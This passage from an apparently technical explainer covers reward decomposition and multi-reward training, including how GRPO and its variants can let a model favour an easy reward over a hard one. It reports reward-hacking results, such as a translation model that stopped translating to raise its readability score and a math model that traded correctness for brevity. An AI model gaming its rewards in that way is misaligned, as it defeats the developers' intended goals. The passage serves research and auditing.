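Juozapaitis and colleagues saw this happen in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, gold bars and treasure, where reaching the treasure ends the episode. In the cell directly below the treasure, the HRA agent kept walking into a wall until the episode ran out. The component values showed why. The treasure value was similar for every action, but moves that did not end the episode had an extra value for gold. HRA had calculated the gold value as if the agent would collect the gold, and the treasure value as if it would take the treasure.

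Their own algorithm, decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ), keeps the components consistent. After each action it does the following:

1. It records the separate reward r_k for each term and the new situation s′.
2. It adds up the component values in s′ and finds a⁺, the action with the highest total.
3. It moves every Q_k(s, a) towards r_k + γ·Q_k(s′, a⁺), where γ discounts later rewards.

HRA differs only in the second step, where each component uses the action with the highest value for that component. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that drQ's components converge to the correct values for the best overall policy if the agent stores its values in a table and keeps trying every action in every situation. The proof does not cover neural networks. In Cliffworld, which is small enough to solve exactly, the error of drQ's neural-network version fell almost to zero, while HRA's stayed large.

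Another older method, a decomposed form of the algorithm SARSA, learns values for the agent's behaviour during training, when the agent sometimes moves at random to explore. Near a cliff, those values reflect falls that the trained agent would never have. Reducing exploration would not fix this, because an explanation also needs accurate values for the inferior actions, which the agent learns only by trying them.

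### Reducing many terms to a few

Juozapaitis and colleagues call the list of differences between two actions' component values a reward difference explanation. The list becomes hard to read when there are many terms, and they note that an agent for the computer game Dota 2 had more than ten. They therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the most important reasons on each side.

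Suppose an agent prefers one action to another by 0.20, made up of these invented contributions.

| Term | Contribution to the lead |
|---|---|
| Rule against lying | +0.40 |
| Rule against causing harm | +0.30 |
| Rule on privacy | +0.05 |
| Learned moral score | −0.45 |
| Task reward | −0.10 |

The negative contributions total 0.55. The positive part of the explanation is the smallest set of positive reasons that exceeds this total. The rule against lying is not enough by itself, but with the rule against causing harm it reaches 0.70. The negative part shows why both rules are necessary. Without the smaller of the two, only 0.40 would remain, so the negative part is the smallest set of negative reasons that exceeds 0.40. The learned score exceeds it alone. The full explanation is that the rules against lying and harm outweighed the learned score, omitting privacy and the task.

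A term can appear in such an explanation without being decisive. If three rules each contribute +0.30 and the learned score contributes −0.35, the explanation must include two of the rules, but removing any one rule would not change the choice, because the other two would still contribute 0.60 against 0.35. When no term favours the alternative, Juozapaitis and colleagues leave the explanation empty because there is no disadvantage to outweigh. That would hide the learned score's small but decisive contribution to the choice of truth over refusal. With only two or three terms, it is better to report every difference.

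The method gave its most surprising result in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft fires its engines to land on a pad. The agent earns 100 points for a safe landing, loses 100 for a crash and loses points for using fuel. It also receives shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning, for staying upright, slowing down and approaching the pad. Juozapaitis and colleagues expected the crash penalty to matter most near the pad. But when they used the method to explain why the agent fired its main engine there instead of doing nothing, the explanation consisted of the shaping rewards for speed and distance. The same was generally true at other decision points. This is an example of hidden dominance in a reward unrelated to morality, and a reader could not have predicted it from the 100-point amounts in the formula.

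A component value also does not show when its reward is expected. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits each value by time step. For the delivery robot, this would separate the reward for the rescue after 7 steps from the reward for the delivery after 14.

### The influence metric for continuous actions

A car can steer at any angle, so there is no short list of actions to compare. Engineers often train such systems with two kinds of network. An actor chooses actions, and a critic estimates their value so that the training algorithm can improve the actor. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) adapts soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm of this type, to learn component values, and calls the result SAC-D.

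SAC-D gives the critic one output for each reward term and trains each output on its own reward, assuming that the current actor chooses all later actions. It then improves the actor using the weighted sum of these outputs. SAC also rewards the actor for varying its actions, and SAC-D treats this bonus as another reward term.

The simplest version performed much worse than ordinary SAC. Because training tends to exaggerate values, SAC keeps two critics and uses the lower estimate. The simplest version does this separately for each term, which distorts the total. If one critic estimates two terms at 5 and 1 and the other at 2 and 4, both totals are 6, but the lower estimates are 2 and 1, which add up to 3. SAC-D takes every term from the critic with the lower total. With that correction, and a method for balancing the training of the different outputs, it performed slightly better than SAC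 across eight simulated environments.

MacGlashan and colleagues define a term's influence as how far the best action would move if the designer removed that term and trained the agent again. Since retraining for every term would take too long, they use an approximation:

I_i = η·‖∇_a Q(s, a) − ∇_a Q_¬i(s, a)‖.

Here ∇_a measures how steeply the value changes as the action changes, Q_¬i is the total without term i, and η is a small step size. Because Q is a sum, the difference is the slope of the weighted term i, so I_i = η·‖w_i·∇_a Q_i(s, a)‖. A term that has the same value for every action still has no influence. Dividing each term's influence by the sum over all terms gives its fractional influence.

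The approximation fails badly for an objective with only two terms. Suppose a delivery vehicle chooses a speed v to maximise

U(v) = −9·(v − 60)² − (v − 20)².

One term is best at 60 km/h and the other at 20, and the vehicle chooses 56. Removing the term that favours 60 would lower the speed by 36 km/h, and removing the other would raise it by 4, so on the original definition their shares of influence are 90 and 10 per cent. The approximation instead gives each term 50 per cent, because the two slopes must cancel at the best speed, here at +72 and −72. This would happen whatever the weights were, so an auditor comparing a rule with a learned score would find them equally influential in every well-optimised decision of this kind. The approximation is more informative with many terms, or early in training, before the actor has found the best action.

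MacGlashan and colleagues used it mainly to find faults in the design of agents. In a difficult environment where a two-legged robot must walk past obstacles, the penalty for falling had more influence than the reward for moving forward early in training, and some agents stood still. Starting the penalty's weight at 0.01 and gradually raising it to 1 produced significantly more forward movement. In Lunar Lander, the shaping rewards kept a large influence throughout training, as in the earlier finding.

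The component values exposed other faults. The predicted value of landing stayed flat after touchdown, when it should have risen as the reward approached. The simulator delayed the reward for many steps, and the agent's observations did not change in the meantime. Adding a measure of how long the craft had been motionless improved the predictions. The predicted value of crashing sometimes rose above zero, which is impossible for a penalty. Juozapaitis and colleagues had found similar impossible values in their HRA agent and traced them to small early errors that training amplified. An auditor can check for impossible values without knowing the correct ones.

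A term can have high influence without being useful. In *LocusRL* (2026), a study of language models that play competitive games, reversing the sign of a rule-based reward made play much worse in all three training runs. But training with the correct sign worked no better than training on the final result alone.

### Do these explanations help people?

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested whether members of the public could work out an agent's priorities from bar charts of its component values. They analysed answers from 127 people who judged simulated drivers and 159 who judged agents playing Pacman. The drivers earned rewards for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping to the right-hand lane. The main Pacman rewards were for eating normal pills, power pills and ghosts.

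Each participant saw either randomly sampled situations or ones chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, a program that picks out moments when the choice of action matters most. Half of the conditions included the bar charts. For each pair of rewards, participants said which one the agent prioritised, or that it was indifferent between them.

In both studies, people who saw the charts correctly identified significantly more priorities (p-values were between 0.014 and 0.018 for driving and below 0.001 for Pacman). HIGHLIGHTS alone helped only in Pacman. Adding it to the charts made no significant difference overall, though it may have helped with close comparisons. One driver received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and the success rates for this agent were as follows:

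| Situations shown | Without charts | With charts |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 18% | 44% |
| Selected by HIGHLIGHTS | 26% | 55% |

Random guessing among the three possible answers would be right 33 per cent of the time, so even the best explanation left many people confused. In the driving study, participants who saw the charts did better than the others but were no more confident or satisfied.

The studies are weaker evidence about whether the charts described the agents accurately. Septon and colleagues noticed that the Pacman agents' priorities did not follow the size of the rewards. An agent with equal weights concentrated on normal pills, which were worth the least, because the maze contains so many of them. The researchers decided which answers were correct by watching the agents play and looking at their component values. The charts displayed the same kind of values, so a participant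 could score well by reading a chart correctly even if it misdescribed the agent. The agents used HRA, and their charts showed the numbers that the agents added up to choose an action, but those numbers can be poor predictions of the rewards that follow, as they were in Cliffworld. The charts came with still images, while the conditions without charts used videos, which may have affected the comparison.

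In two more studies with simulated drivers, Amitai and colleagues showed participants what would have happened over the next seven steps if the agent had taken its second-best action. People who saw both these simulated outcomes and the bar charts understood the agents better than those who saw only one. The charts give the expected rewards, and the simulated outcomes show what those rewards stand for. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) reports that participants in an earlier study of reward decomposition scored 60 per cent of the maximum. It also notes that the method works only if developers design the agent and its reward for it from the start.

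### Moral rewards and language models

Few researchers have applied reward decomposition to moral rewards. *Strategy Masking* (Keane, Keyser and Kedziora, 2025) comes closest, with agents that play the card game Coup. Players may lie about which hidden cards they hold, and the program can identify every lie. The agents learned separate values for winning, challenging opponents, lying successfully and baiting opponents into false challenges. A win earned 10 points and each other event earned 1.

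During training, one agent chose its actions only by the value of winning, but it still learned the other three values. Keane and colleagues then changed the weight on lying without retraining the agent. At a weight of 1, up to 70 per cent of its actions were lies. At negative weights, lying fell almost to zero and the agent won nearly as often as before. They also calculated what the agent would have done with a different weight in situations from 5,000 recorded games. An auditor could use the same test to find the individual decisions that a moral term determines.

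The limitation is that the values are based on the agent's old behaviour. For example, its value for lying includes later lies that the reweighted agent would no longer tell. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) has the same problem when it changes the weights on fixed component values. It describes the result as a sensitivity analysis, not an estimate of how players would act under a new reward. MacGlashan and colleagues give a similar warning about SAC-D.

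Some language model systems also use component values. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate value function for each of up to ten objectives, including helpfulness and safety. A reference model writes several possible continuations of a response. The program calculates weights that emphasise the objectives doing worst, picks the continuation with the highest weighted value, and repeats this for the next stretch of text. Son and colleagues did not design the method for explanation, but an engineer who logged the values and the weights, which change at every step, could split the weighted value behind each choice exactly by objective. However, the values predict what would happen if the reference model wrote the rest of the response alone, whereas the program keeps choosing among its continuations.

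Other developers decompose rewards to improve training. Terzolo and Sinha (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, train language model agents with a separate advantage for each part of a task. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) uses a critic with several outputs to compute a separate advantage for each reward term in robot training. An auditor could use records of these advantages to see which term was driving an update, but not which term decided a later action.

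Philosophers disagree about whether such a split gives an agent's moral reasons. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) argues that separate rewards for separate ethical values let us speak of different moral reasons for an action. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) doubts that an account based on estimated rewards can morally justify an action, even when the agent has an added mechanism for explaining itself. An auditor can use the split without settling this disagreement, because a term can determine a choice whether or not the term is a good reason for that choice.

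### Looking inside the learned score

Attributing the decision to the learned score doesn't explain why that score favoured the comforting lie by 0.30. The reason may be that the user was distressed, or that the lie was more fluently written. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a general weakness of reward decomposition, and trains agents to identify which features of a situation each component depends on. For language models, *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates possible reasons why a reward model scored one response higher than another, such as a clearer structure or more supporting detail. It then tests each reason by adding the feature to one response or removing it from another.

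Such tests are necessary because an exact breakdown can still be misleading about causes. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, studied two reward models with 8 billion parameters each. A reward model's score is a sum of contributions from its layers, so the software can divide it exactly. Nadaf compared these contributions with the effect of replacing a component's activity on the preferred response with its activity on the rejected one. Over about 695 pairs of responses per model, the rank correlation between the two measures was −0.256 for one model and −0.027 for the other, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Later layers use the output of earlier ones and may compensate for a change, so a component's direct contribution does not show what would happen without it. The rule penalty and the learned score avoid this problem if the system calculates them separately before adding them.

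### When the policy is a separate network

An agent that picks the action with the highest total value uses the component values in every decision. In SAC-D, a separate actor network chooses the action without using those values directly. It learned from the critic, and may not have learned perfectly. If the critic gives the highest value to telling the truth but the actor refuses to answer, splitting the critic's values would explain a decision that the system did not make. An auditor should first check that the actor's choice has the highest total, and then compare the predicted components with the rewards that follow, as MacGlashan and colleagues did for landing. They note that the connection between component values and actions is weaker still when an algorithm improves the policy directly from the rewards it has collected.

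*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) starts from the policy and measures how features of a situation change the probability of each action. This method works for any policy, but it attributes behaviour to features of the situation, not to terms of the reward.

Many chatbots are trained without a critic. An engineer could still estimate component values afterwards by sampling the chatbot's responses and training a network to predict their score on each term. Even perfect estimates would describe only the results of the chatbot's actions. Two chatbots that behave identically have identical component values, even if one learned to avoid lies because of the rule penalty and the other by copying honest examples.

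## Does a model trained on a blend inherit its weights?

The nominal weights of a blended reward affect the finished model only through the training updates. The algorithm rescales the rewards before each update, some rewards are much easier to earn than others, and a term has no effect once every response scores the same on it. A model's effective priorities can therefore differ greatly from the nominal weights even when training works as intended. The developer can often see this in the training records, which hold each response's score on each term.

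### How group-relative training works

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for training language models. It needs no critic, because it calculates advantages by comparing several responses to the same prompt:

1. The model writes a group of responses to one prompt.
2. The program scores each response on every term and adds up the weighted scores to get a total, U.
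3. It subtracts the group's average total from U and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage, A.
4. The algorithm makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely, within a limit on how far one update can go.

Suppose the chatbot from the first section writes one response of each kind, and each nominal weight is 0.5. The last column shows a variant, discussed below, that standardises each term separately.

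| Response | Total U | GRPO advantage | Advantage with separate standardising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting lie | −0.050 | −1.41 | −0.01 |
| Gentle truth | 0.300 | +0.78 | +0.17 |
| Polite refusal | 0.275 | +0.63 | −0.16 |

When the group contains all three responses, GRPO strongly discourages the lie and encourages the truth and the refusal almost equally. In a group of two, the weights determine which response the update favours but not how strongly. If the group contains only the truth and the refusal, their advantages are +1 and −1, although their totals differ by just 0.025. If it contains only the truth and the lie, the advantages are also +1 and −1 at any rule weight between 0.23, the switching weight, and 1.

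A response can also do well on an important term and still have a negative advantage. In the group of two, this happens to the refusal even though it keeps the rule. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that a correct answer can also have a negative advantage when other terms lower its total.

### Which term sets the advantage?

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive the correlation between each term and the advantage when groups are very large:

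Corr(R_i, A) = (σ_i² + Σ Cov(R_i, R_j)) / (σ·σ_i).

R_i is a term after weighting, σ_i is its standard deviation, σ is the standard deviation of the total, and the sum covers all the other terms j. If two independent rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total's standard deviation is √26, or about 5.1. Their correlations with the total are then 1/5.1 and 5/5.1, or 0.20 and 0.98. For independent terms, the effective weight is the square of the correlation, which is about 4 per cent for the first reward and 96 per cent for the second.

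Random noise adds to a term's spread just as real differences in quality do. In one simulation, Ichihara and colleagues based three rewards on the same underlying quality but added a different amount of noise to each, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all.

The same imbalance appeared in language models trained to translate English into Japanese. The reward was the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score, and readability varied more in the plotted training run. GRPO raised the average readability of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.67 to 0.90 and lowered its accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. The model avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its "translations" restated the source sentence in simpler English and scored 0.99 for readability. In a similar test with Chinese, 68.7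 per cent of the outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7 per cent before training. A large penalty for non-Chinese text reduced this to 1.2 per cent, so an explicit rule can prevent such a failure if a program can check whether the output follows it.

The correlation formula can mislead a developer when breaches of a rule are rare and groups are small. The table below uses the earlier example, in which the two terms are uncorrelated and have equal weights, and the learned score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each cell gives the approximate correlation of the advantage with the learned score, then with the penalty (counted as a deduction).

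| Responses that break the rule | Very large groups | Groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.12 / 0.99 | 0.25 / 0.89 |
| 1% | 0.45 / 0.89 | 0.90 / 0.27 |
| 0.1% | 0.85 / 0.53 | 0.96 / 0.09 |

If one response in a hundred breaks the rule, about 92 per cent of groups of eight contain no violations. In those groups only the learned score varies, and dividing by the group's standard deviation scales its small differences up to a standard deviation of one. The penalty can therefore account for 80 per cent of the variance in total reward while the learned score determines nearly all the updates.

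### Standardising each term separately

Ichihara and colleagues' method, MO-GRPO, standardises each term within the group before adding the terms together. If the K terms are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage. In the Chinese test, only 5.6 per cent of outputs from the model trained with this method were in the wrong language, even without the penalty.

But equal influence may be the wrong aim for a moral rule. In the chatbot's group, separate standardising raises the lie's advantage from −1.41 to −0.01, because its high learned score now almost cancels its penalty. The refusal, which breaks no rule, ends up with a lower advantage than the lie. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting can cause problems when some objectives matter more than others, as with safety and style, and suggest giving each standardised term its own weight. *Don't Mix Rewards,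 Mix Policies* (2026) describes separate normalisation as a form of implicit weighting.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, introduces a second method of this kind. It points out that GRPO can give different combinations of rewards identical advantages. Suppose there are two yes-or-no rewards and two responses, one of which earns neither reward. GRPO gives the other response the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. GDPO standardises each reward separately, so that response's advantage is twice as large when it earns both rewards as when it earns one. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts.

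Liu and colleagues compared these algorithms by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use software tools. The model received one reward, either 0 or 1, for correct formatting and another, from −3 to 3, for correct tool calls. They also tested a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Algorithm | Tool-calling accuracy | Outputs in the correct format |
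|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

All three used the same rewards and weights. Without the division, the model learned to call tools about as well as under GRPO but never learned the format. A developer who knew only the reward formula could not have told these models apart.

### When changing the weight changes almost nothing

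In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained models to solve competition mathematics problems. A response earned one point for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). With equal weights on the two rewards, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 of the 500 training steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered, more fully under GDPO than under GRPO.

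A 7-billion-parameter model was trained with different length weights and tested on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Before training, 85.6 per cent of its answers were too long. With both weights at 1, the share was 2.1 per cent after GRPO and 0.2 per cent after GDPO. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 changed these figures by 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points, while lowering it to 0.5 changed them by only 0.2 and 0.6 points, so the effect did not grow steadily as the weight fell. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased the share of overlong answers.

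Liu and colleagues conclude that a model often maximises the easier reward whatever weights the developer assigns, but the reward formula explains part of this result. GRPO training with equal weights reduced accuracy on AIME from 55.4 to 50.2 per cent, a loss of 0.052 points per answer. The share of answers within the length limit rose from 14.4 to 97.9 per cent, a gain of 0.835 points before weighting. The trained model therefore has a higher average reward than the original at any length weight above about 0.06. At a length weight of 0.25, bringing every answer within the limit can offset a loss of up to 25 percentage points of accuracy, although a designer might think that this weight makes correctness four times as important as length.

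*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* includes a similar result for an 8-billion-parameter model trained with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. With fixed weights under GRPO, the model's average accuracy was 83.2 per cent when accuracy had either half or a third of the weight, and 83.7 per cent when it had a quarter.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) includes a proof that training can favour an easy reward over a difficult one. In the simplest case, a model can either try for the difficult reward, which it earns with probability ρ, or collect the easy one, which it always earns. It cannot do both. With equal weights, the expected totals are ρ and 1, so the easy reward gives the higher total unless the model always succeeds at the difficult task. In a simulation that allowed some overlap between the rewards, the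 model succeeded in about 90 per cent of its attempts at the difficult task. It initially tried for the difficult reward in 45 per cent of cases and the easy one in 5 per cent. Training first increased its attempts at the difficult task and later eliminated them.

If the easy reward has weight w, its expected value is w, so it still outweighs the difficult reward on any prompt where ρ is below w. Lowering the weight therefore preserves correctness on prompts the model can already answer, but not on the hardest ones. In Li and colleagues' experiments with language models, a lower weight delayed the loss of correctness without preventing it, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed at another. One model trained on correctness alone found the remainder of a large division in 205 tokens, while the version with an added reward for brevity gave a wrong answer in eight tokens. MO-GRPO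 did not prevent the problem, because equalising the terms' spread does not make the difficult reward easier to earn.

Both teams found that it helps to give the easy reward only to responses that also earn the difficult one. When Liu and colleagues paid the length reward only for correct answers, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of overlong answers, as a designer would expect. A similar condition in Li and colleagues' experiments raised the share of problems that a 4-billion-parameter model solved within four attempts from 22.0 to 58.1 per cent.

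### What happens once a model has mastered a term

A term is saturated when the model already earns almost all the reward that term offers. In the tool-calling task, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) found in *SAW* that the correctness reward levelled off after about 25 to 30 steps under GRPO, while the format reward stayed near zero until correctness had mostly stopped improving. A developer might have expected the format to be easier to learn, so measuring the order of learning is safer than guessing it.

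A saturated term can still influence updates through small leftover differences between responses. Standardising each term separately makes this worse. He et al. give an example in which random variations of 0.05 in a nearly perfect reward become advantages of 1.41, almost as large as the 1.73 from a reward that the model is still learning.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, propose reducing a term's weight as the model masters it. They measure saturation by how far the batch average has moved from the term's lowest possible value to its highest:

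s = (average − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).

They then replace the nominal weight w with

w·(1 − s)^γ,

where γ controls the strength of the adjustment, and apply the new weight to the separately standardised term. This deliberately departs from the stated weights. If γ is 1 and two terms have equal nominal weights but saturations of 0.9 and 0.5, the second term has five times the adjusted weight of the first.

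On mathematics problems, the method was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons but produced more overlong answers in 10 of them. In a separate test with three training runs per setting, the average correctness reward was 0.448 for GDPO, 0.476 with γ at 0.25 and 0.540 with γ at 1. Across the same settings, the average length reward fell from 0.997 to 0.986 and then to 0.899.

The same adjustment could be dangerous when applied to a moral rule. Suppose 99 per cent of the chatbot's responses keep the rule, the average learned score is 0.6 and both nominal weights are 1. With γ at 0.75, the adjusted weights are 0.03 for the rule and 0.50 for the learned score. In the group with one lie, one truth and one refusal, the combined scores are now +0.66 for the lie, −0.25 for the truth and −0.41 for the refusal. A final rescaling across the batch does not change these signs, so training would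 make the chatbot more likely to lie. The rule would regain weight as lies became more common, but if the average learned score stayed the same, the lie's combined score in such groups would remain positive until about 40 per cent of all responses broke the rule.

Wang and colleagues calculate exactly when such a reversal happens. Take a response that does well on the more saturated term and badly on the other. Let χ be the size of its first weighted score divided by the size of its second, and let b_1 and b_2 be the two terms' values of 1 − s. If χ is above 1, the advantage turns negative once γ exceeds

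ln χ / ln(b_2/b_1).

For the gentle truth, this is ln(1.31)/ln(40), or only about 0.07. Wang and colleagues also warn that their method does not guarantee that a model keeps what it has already learned.

Errors in a reward can make it look as if the model hasn't mastered a term when it has. Wang and colleagues tested this by setting the length reward to zero for a random 30 per cent of responses. Correctness fell by 5.9 percentage points under GDPO, about half of what training had gained, and by 2.1 points under their own method with γ at 0.75. A rule classifier with frequent false alarms could have a similar effect, because the penalty would keep varying after the model stopped breaking the rule.

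### Training on moral rewards

Two studies trained agents on moral rewards. In the first, *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) trained language models to play the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, a repeated game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. One version of the reward was the game's payoff plus 0.5 times a score for acting morally. Another replaced that score with a second language model's rating of the moral reasoning. Singh used PPO, an older algorithm that estimates the expected reward with a critic instead of a group of responses.

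Singh then placed the models in 205 moral scenarios, with and without instructions to adopt an amoral persona, and measured how much those instructions worsened their choices on a scale from 0 to 1. The table covers a 27-billion-parameter model, and the training runs shown included some similar instructions.

| Reward added to the payoff | How often it was active | Worsening under amoral instructions |
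|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.175 |
| Random number | Every game | 0.168 |
| Moral action score | 10 of 3,040 games | 0.045 |
| Moral reasoning score | Every game | 0.030 |

The random reward had the same range as the reasoning score and was active just as often, so the benefit of the reasoning score came from its content. The judge's scores may still reflect something other than morality. Nobody checked them against human moral judgments, and a model could learn to write longer answers or name ethical theories only because the judge gives those answers higher scores.

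The action score's effect is harder to explain. The model already cooperated more than 95 per cent of the time, so the score was active in only about 0.3 per cent of games, and the training curves looked flat. Yet in a smaller test, models trained on the payoff alone worsened by 0.153, almost as much as the untrained model, while those also trained on the action score worsened by only 0.032. A developer reading only the training curves might have concluded that the score had no effect. Singh suggests that rare rewards may still steer training if they always point in the same direction, but did not test a rare reward with no moral content. The result is evidence that a term can affect training more than its logged activity suggests, but it is not evidence that the term's moral content caused the effect.

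Singh also found that the reasoning score varied less in smaller models, with a standard deviation of 0.01 for a 2-billion-parameter model, 0.04 for a 9-billion one and 0.05 for the 27-billion one. The smallest model's resistance to the amoral instructions was 0.020 lower with the reasoning score than with the action score. The gap was 0.015 for the middle model and had disappeared for the largest. Singh argues that a nearly constant score rewards moral language without encouraging different actions. But the models also differ in size, and three models are too few to separate the effect of size from the effect of the score's spread.

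Each model was trained with only one of the two moral scores, so the study does not show which would dominate in a blend. Training with either score also lowered the 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy on yes-or-no moral questions from 78 to 66.5 per cent.

The second study tests a written rule against a task reward, with no learned moral score. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) trained agents in Craftax, a survival game. Each rule violation, such as killing a harmless creature, incurred a fixed penalty of 10 points, multiplied by a weight from 0.1 to 10. The agent killed a harmless creature in 95 per cent of episodes with no penalty, 76 per cent at a weight of 0.1, and about 1 per cent at a weight of 1.

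Here the weight set how many points the agent lost for each kill. A kill gained the agent about 2.5 points, so killing still raised its total reward under a penalty of 1 point but lowered it under a penalty of 10. Unlike the length reward in the mathematics experiments, the penalty competed with a gain that the researchers could estimate in the same units.

Training methods still differed in important ways that average scores didn't show. One method used a fixed weight, and another adjusted the weight during training until the average number of violations met a target. In a third, game points counted only while the current episode had at most one violation. The table compares agents with similar average scores.

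| Training method | Average game score | Episodes with two or more kills | Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |
| Adjusted weight | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Limit within each episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |

On a graph of average score against average violations, all the methods lay along the same curve. The weighted sum lets good episodes offset bad ones, and a developer who logs only averages will not notice if violations are concentrated in a few episodes.

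Another of the study's rules forbade attacking distant enemies. Even without a penalty, the agent broke this rule only about 1.4 times in 100,000 steps, so the penalty had almost no behaviour to change. Every training method produced an agent that followed the rule, but that is not evidence that the penalty caused the good behaviour.

A behaviour can also change when no term rewards it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this with a small simulated policy trained by GRPO. A trait absent from the reward became more common if it was positively correlated with the rewarded quality, and less common if the correlation was negative. The paper predicts these changes with the Price equation, which biologists use to relate changes in a trait to its covariance with reproductive success. A chatbot might become more honest without a rule against lying if its honest responses tend to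 earn higher learned scores.

### How far do results on length and correctness apply to moral terms?

GRPO's arithmetic is the same for any reward, so its results about a term's spread hold for moral terms without a separate experiment.

It is less clear which moral term would be easy to satisfy. Reducing the token count is easy because a program can count tokens exactly and a model can always write less. A rule against harmful content may be just as easy to satisfy, because the model can refuse to answer. The smallest chatbot in Ball and Haupt's study did this when it was trained only on the filter's score. A rule against lying may be harder, because the model has to know the truth. The learned score could also be easy to raise if the model finds wording that the scoring model overrates.

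Making one reward conditional on another is also riskier in moral training than in the mathematics experiments, where a program compared each answer with a known solution. The chatbot equivalent would count the learned score only when a response follows the rule, as in the earlier formula U = L·(1 − P). This stops a high learned score from offsetting a lie, but it also makes every mistake by the rule classifier more damaging. Making the rule conditional on the learned score would be worse, because a harmful response with a low score would receive no penalty.

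The sizes of these effects are the findings least likely to transfer to other systems. A length weight of 0.25 mattered on AIME because of the particular model, limit and problems used. None of the experiments in this section trained a language model on both a written moral rule and a learned moral score while varying their weights, so a developer has to measure the size of the effect in each new system.

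### What to log during training

A developer can calculate the following from scores that the training program already produces. The calculations cost almost nothing compared with training another model.

| Measurement | How to calculate it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Standard deviation of each weighted term within each group | One term varying much more than the others |
| Active groups | Share of groups in which the term varies at all | A rule that rarely affects an update |
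| Correlation with the advantage | Compare each term with the final advantage, after all rescaling | The term that most updates follow |
| Correlation between terms | Compare the terms within each group | A rule and a learned score that pull in opposite directions |
| Saturation | (average − minimum) / (maximum − minimum) | A term that the model has mastered, or one it has never begun to learn |

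The developer should record these throughout training, because the answer can change within a few dozen steps. If the algorithm adjusts the weights, the log should include the adjusted values. With PPO, the developer can compare responses to the same prompt if there are several. Otherwise, the developer can use the advantage, which is calculated partly from the critic's estimates.

He and colleagues use the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the average, to decide which term the model can still learn from. For a yes-or-no rule, this coefficient depends on how the program records the result. If 1 per cent of responses break the rule, the coefficient is about 10 when the program records breaches as 1, but only 0.1 when it records compliance as 1. He and colleagues shift negative rewards so that the lowest possible value is close to zero, so a penalty for breaking the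 rule would get the lower figure. The standard deviation is the same either way, so it is safer to compare.

The log should also separate ordinary prompts from those that encourage rule-breaking. A penalty for lying may be inactive in 99 per cent of groups and still determine the advantage whenever a distressed user asks for reassurance. It is also worth saving the individual responses that incur a penalty, because a few of them may be the only examples from which the model could have learned the rule.

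## Can a finished model's priorities be inferred from its choices?

An outside auditor often has neither the reward terms nor the training records, and can only question the finished model. Researchers who study human decisions have the same problem, so they use people's choices to estimate how much weight each consideration carries. This method also works on language models, but an auditor using it can mistake a habit, such as favouring the first option, for a moral priority.

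### Fitting weights to choices

The auditor writes pairs of options that differ in whether they break a rule and in how good their outcomes are. For example, the rule might be to keep promises, and the outcome might be the number of people who benefit. The two features must vary independently, so breaking the promise should help more people in some pairs, fewer in others and the same number in the rest. If it always helped exactly three more people, the auditor couldn't tell weak respect for promises from strong concern for how many people benefit.

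The auditor shows the model each pair several times and fits its choices to

P(choose a) = σ(β_1·Δx_1 + … + β_K·Δx_K).

Δx_k is option a's value on feature k minus option b's. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, so a sum of 0 gives 50 per cent and a sum of 2 gives 88 per cent. Logistic regression then finds the coefficients β_k that make the observed choices most probable.

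The table shows two invented models. The last three columns give how often each one breaks a promise in order to help 2, 4 or 8 more people.

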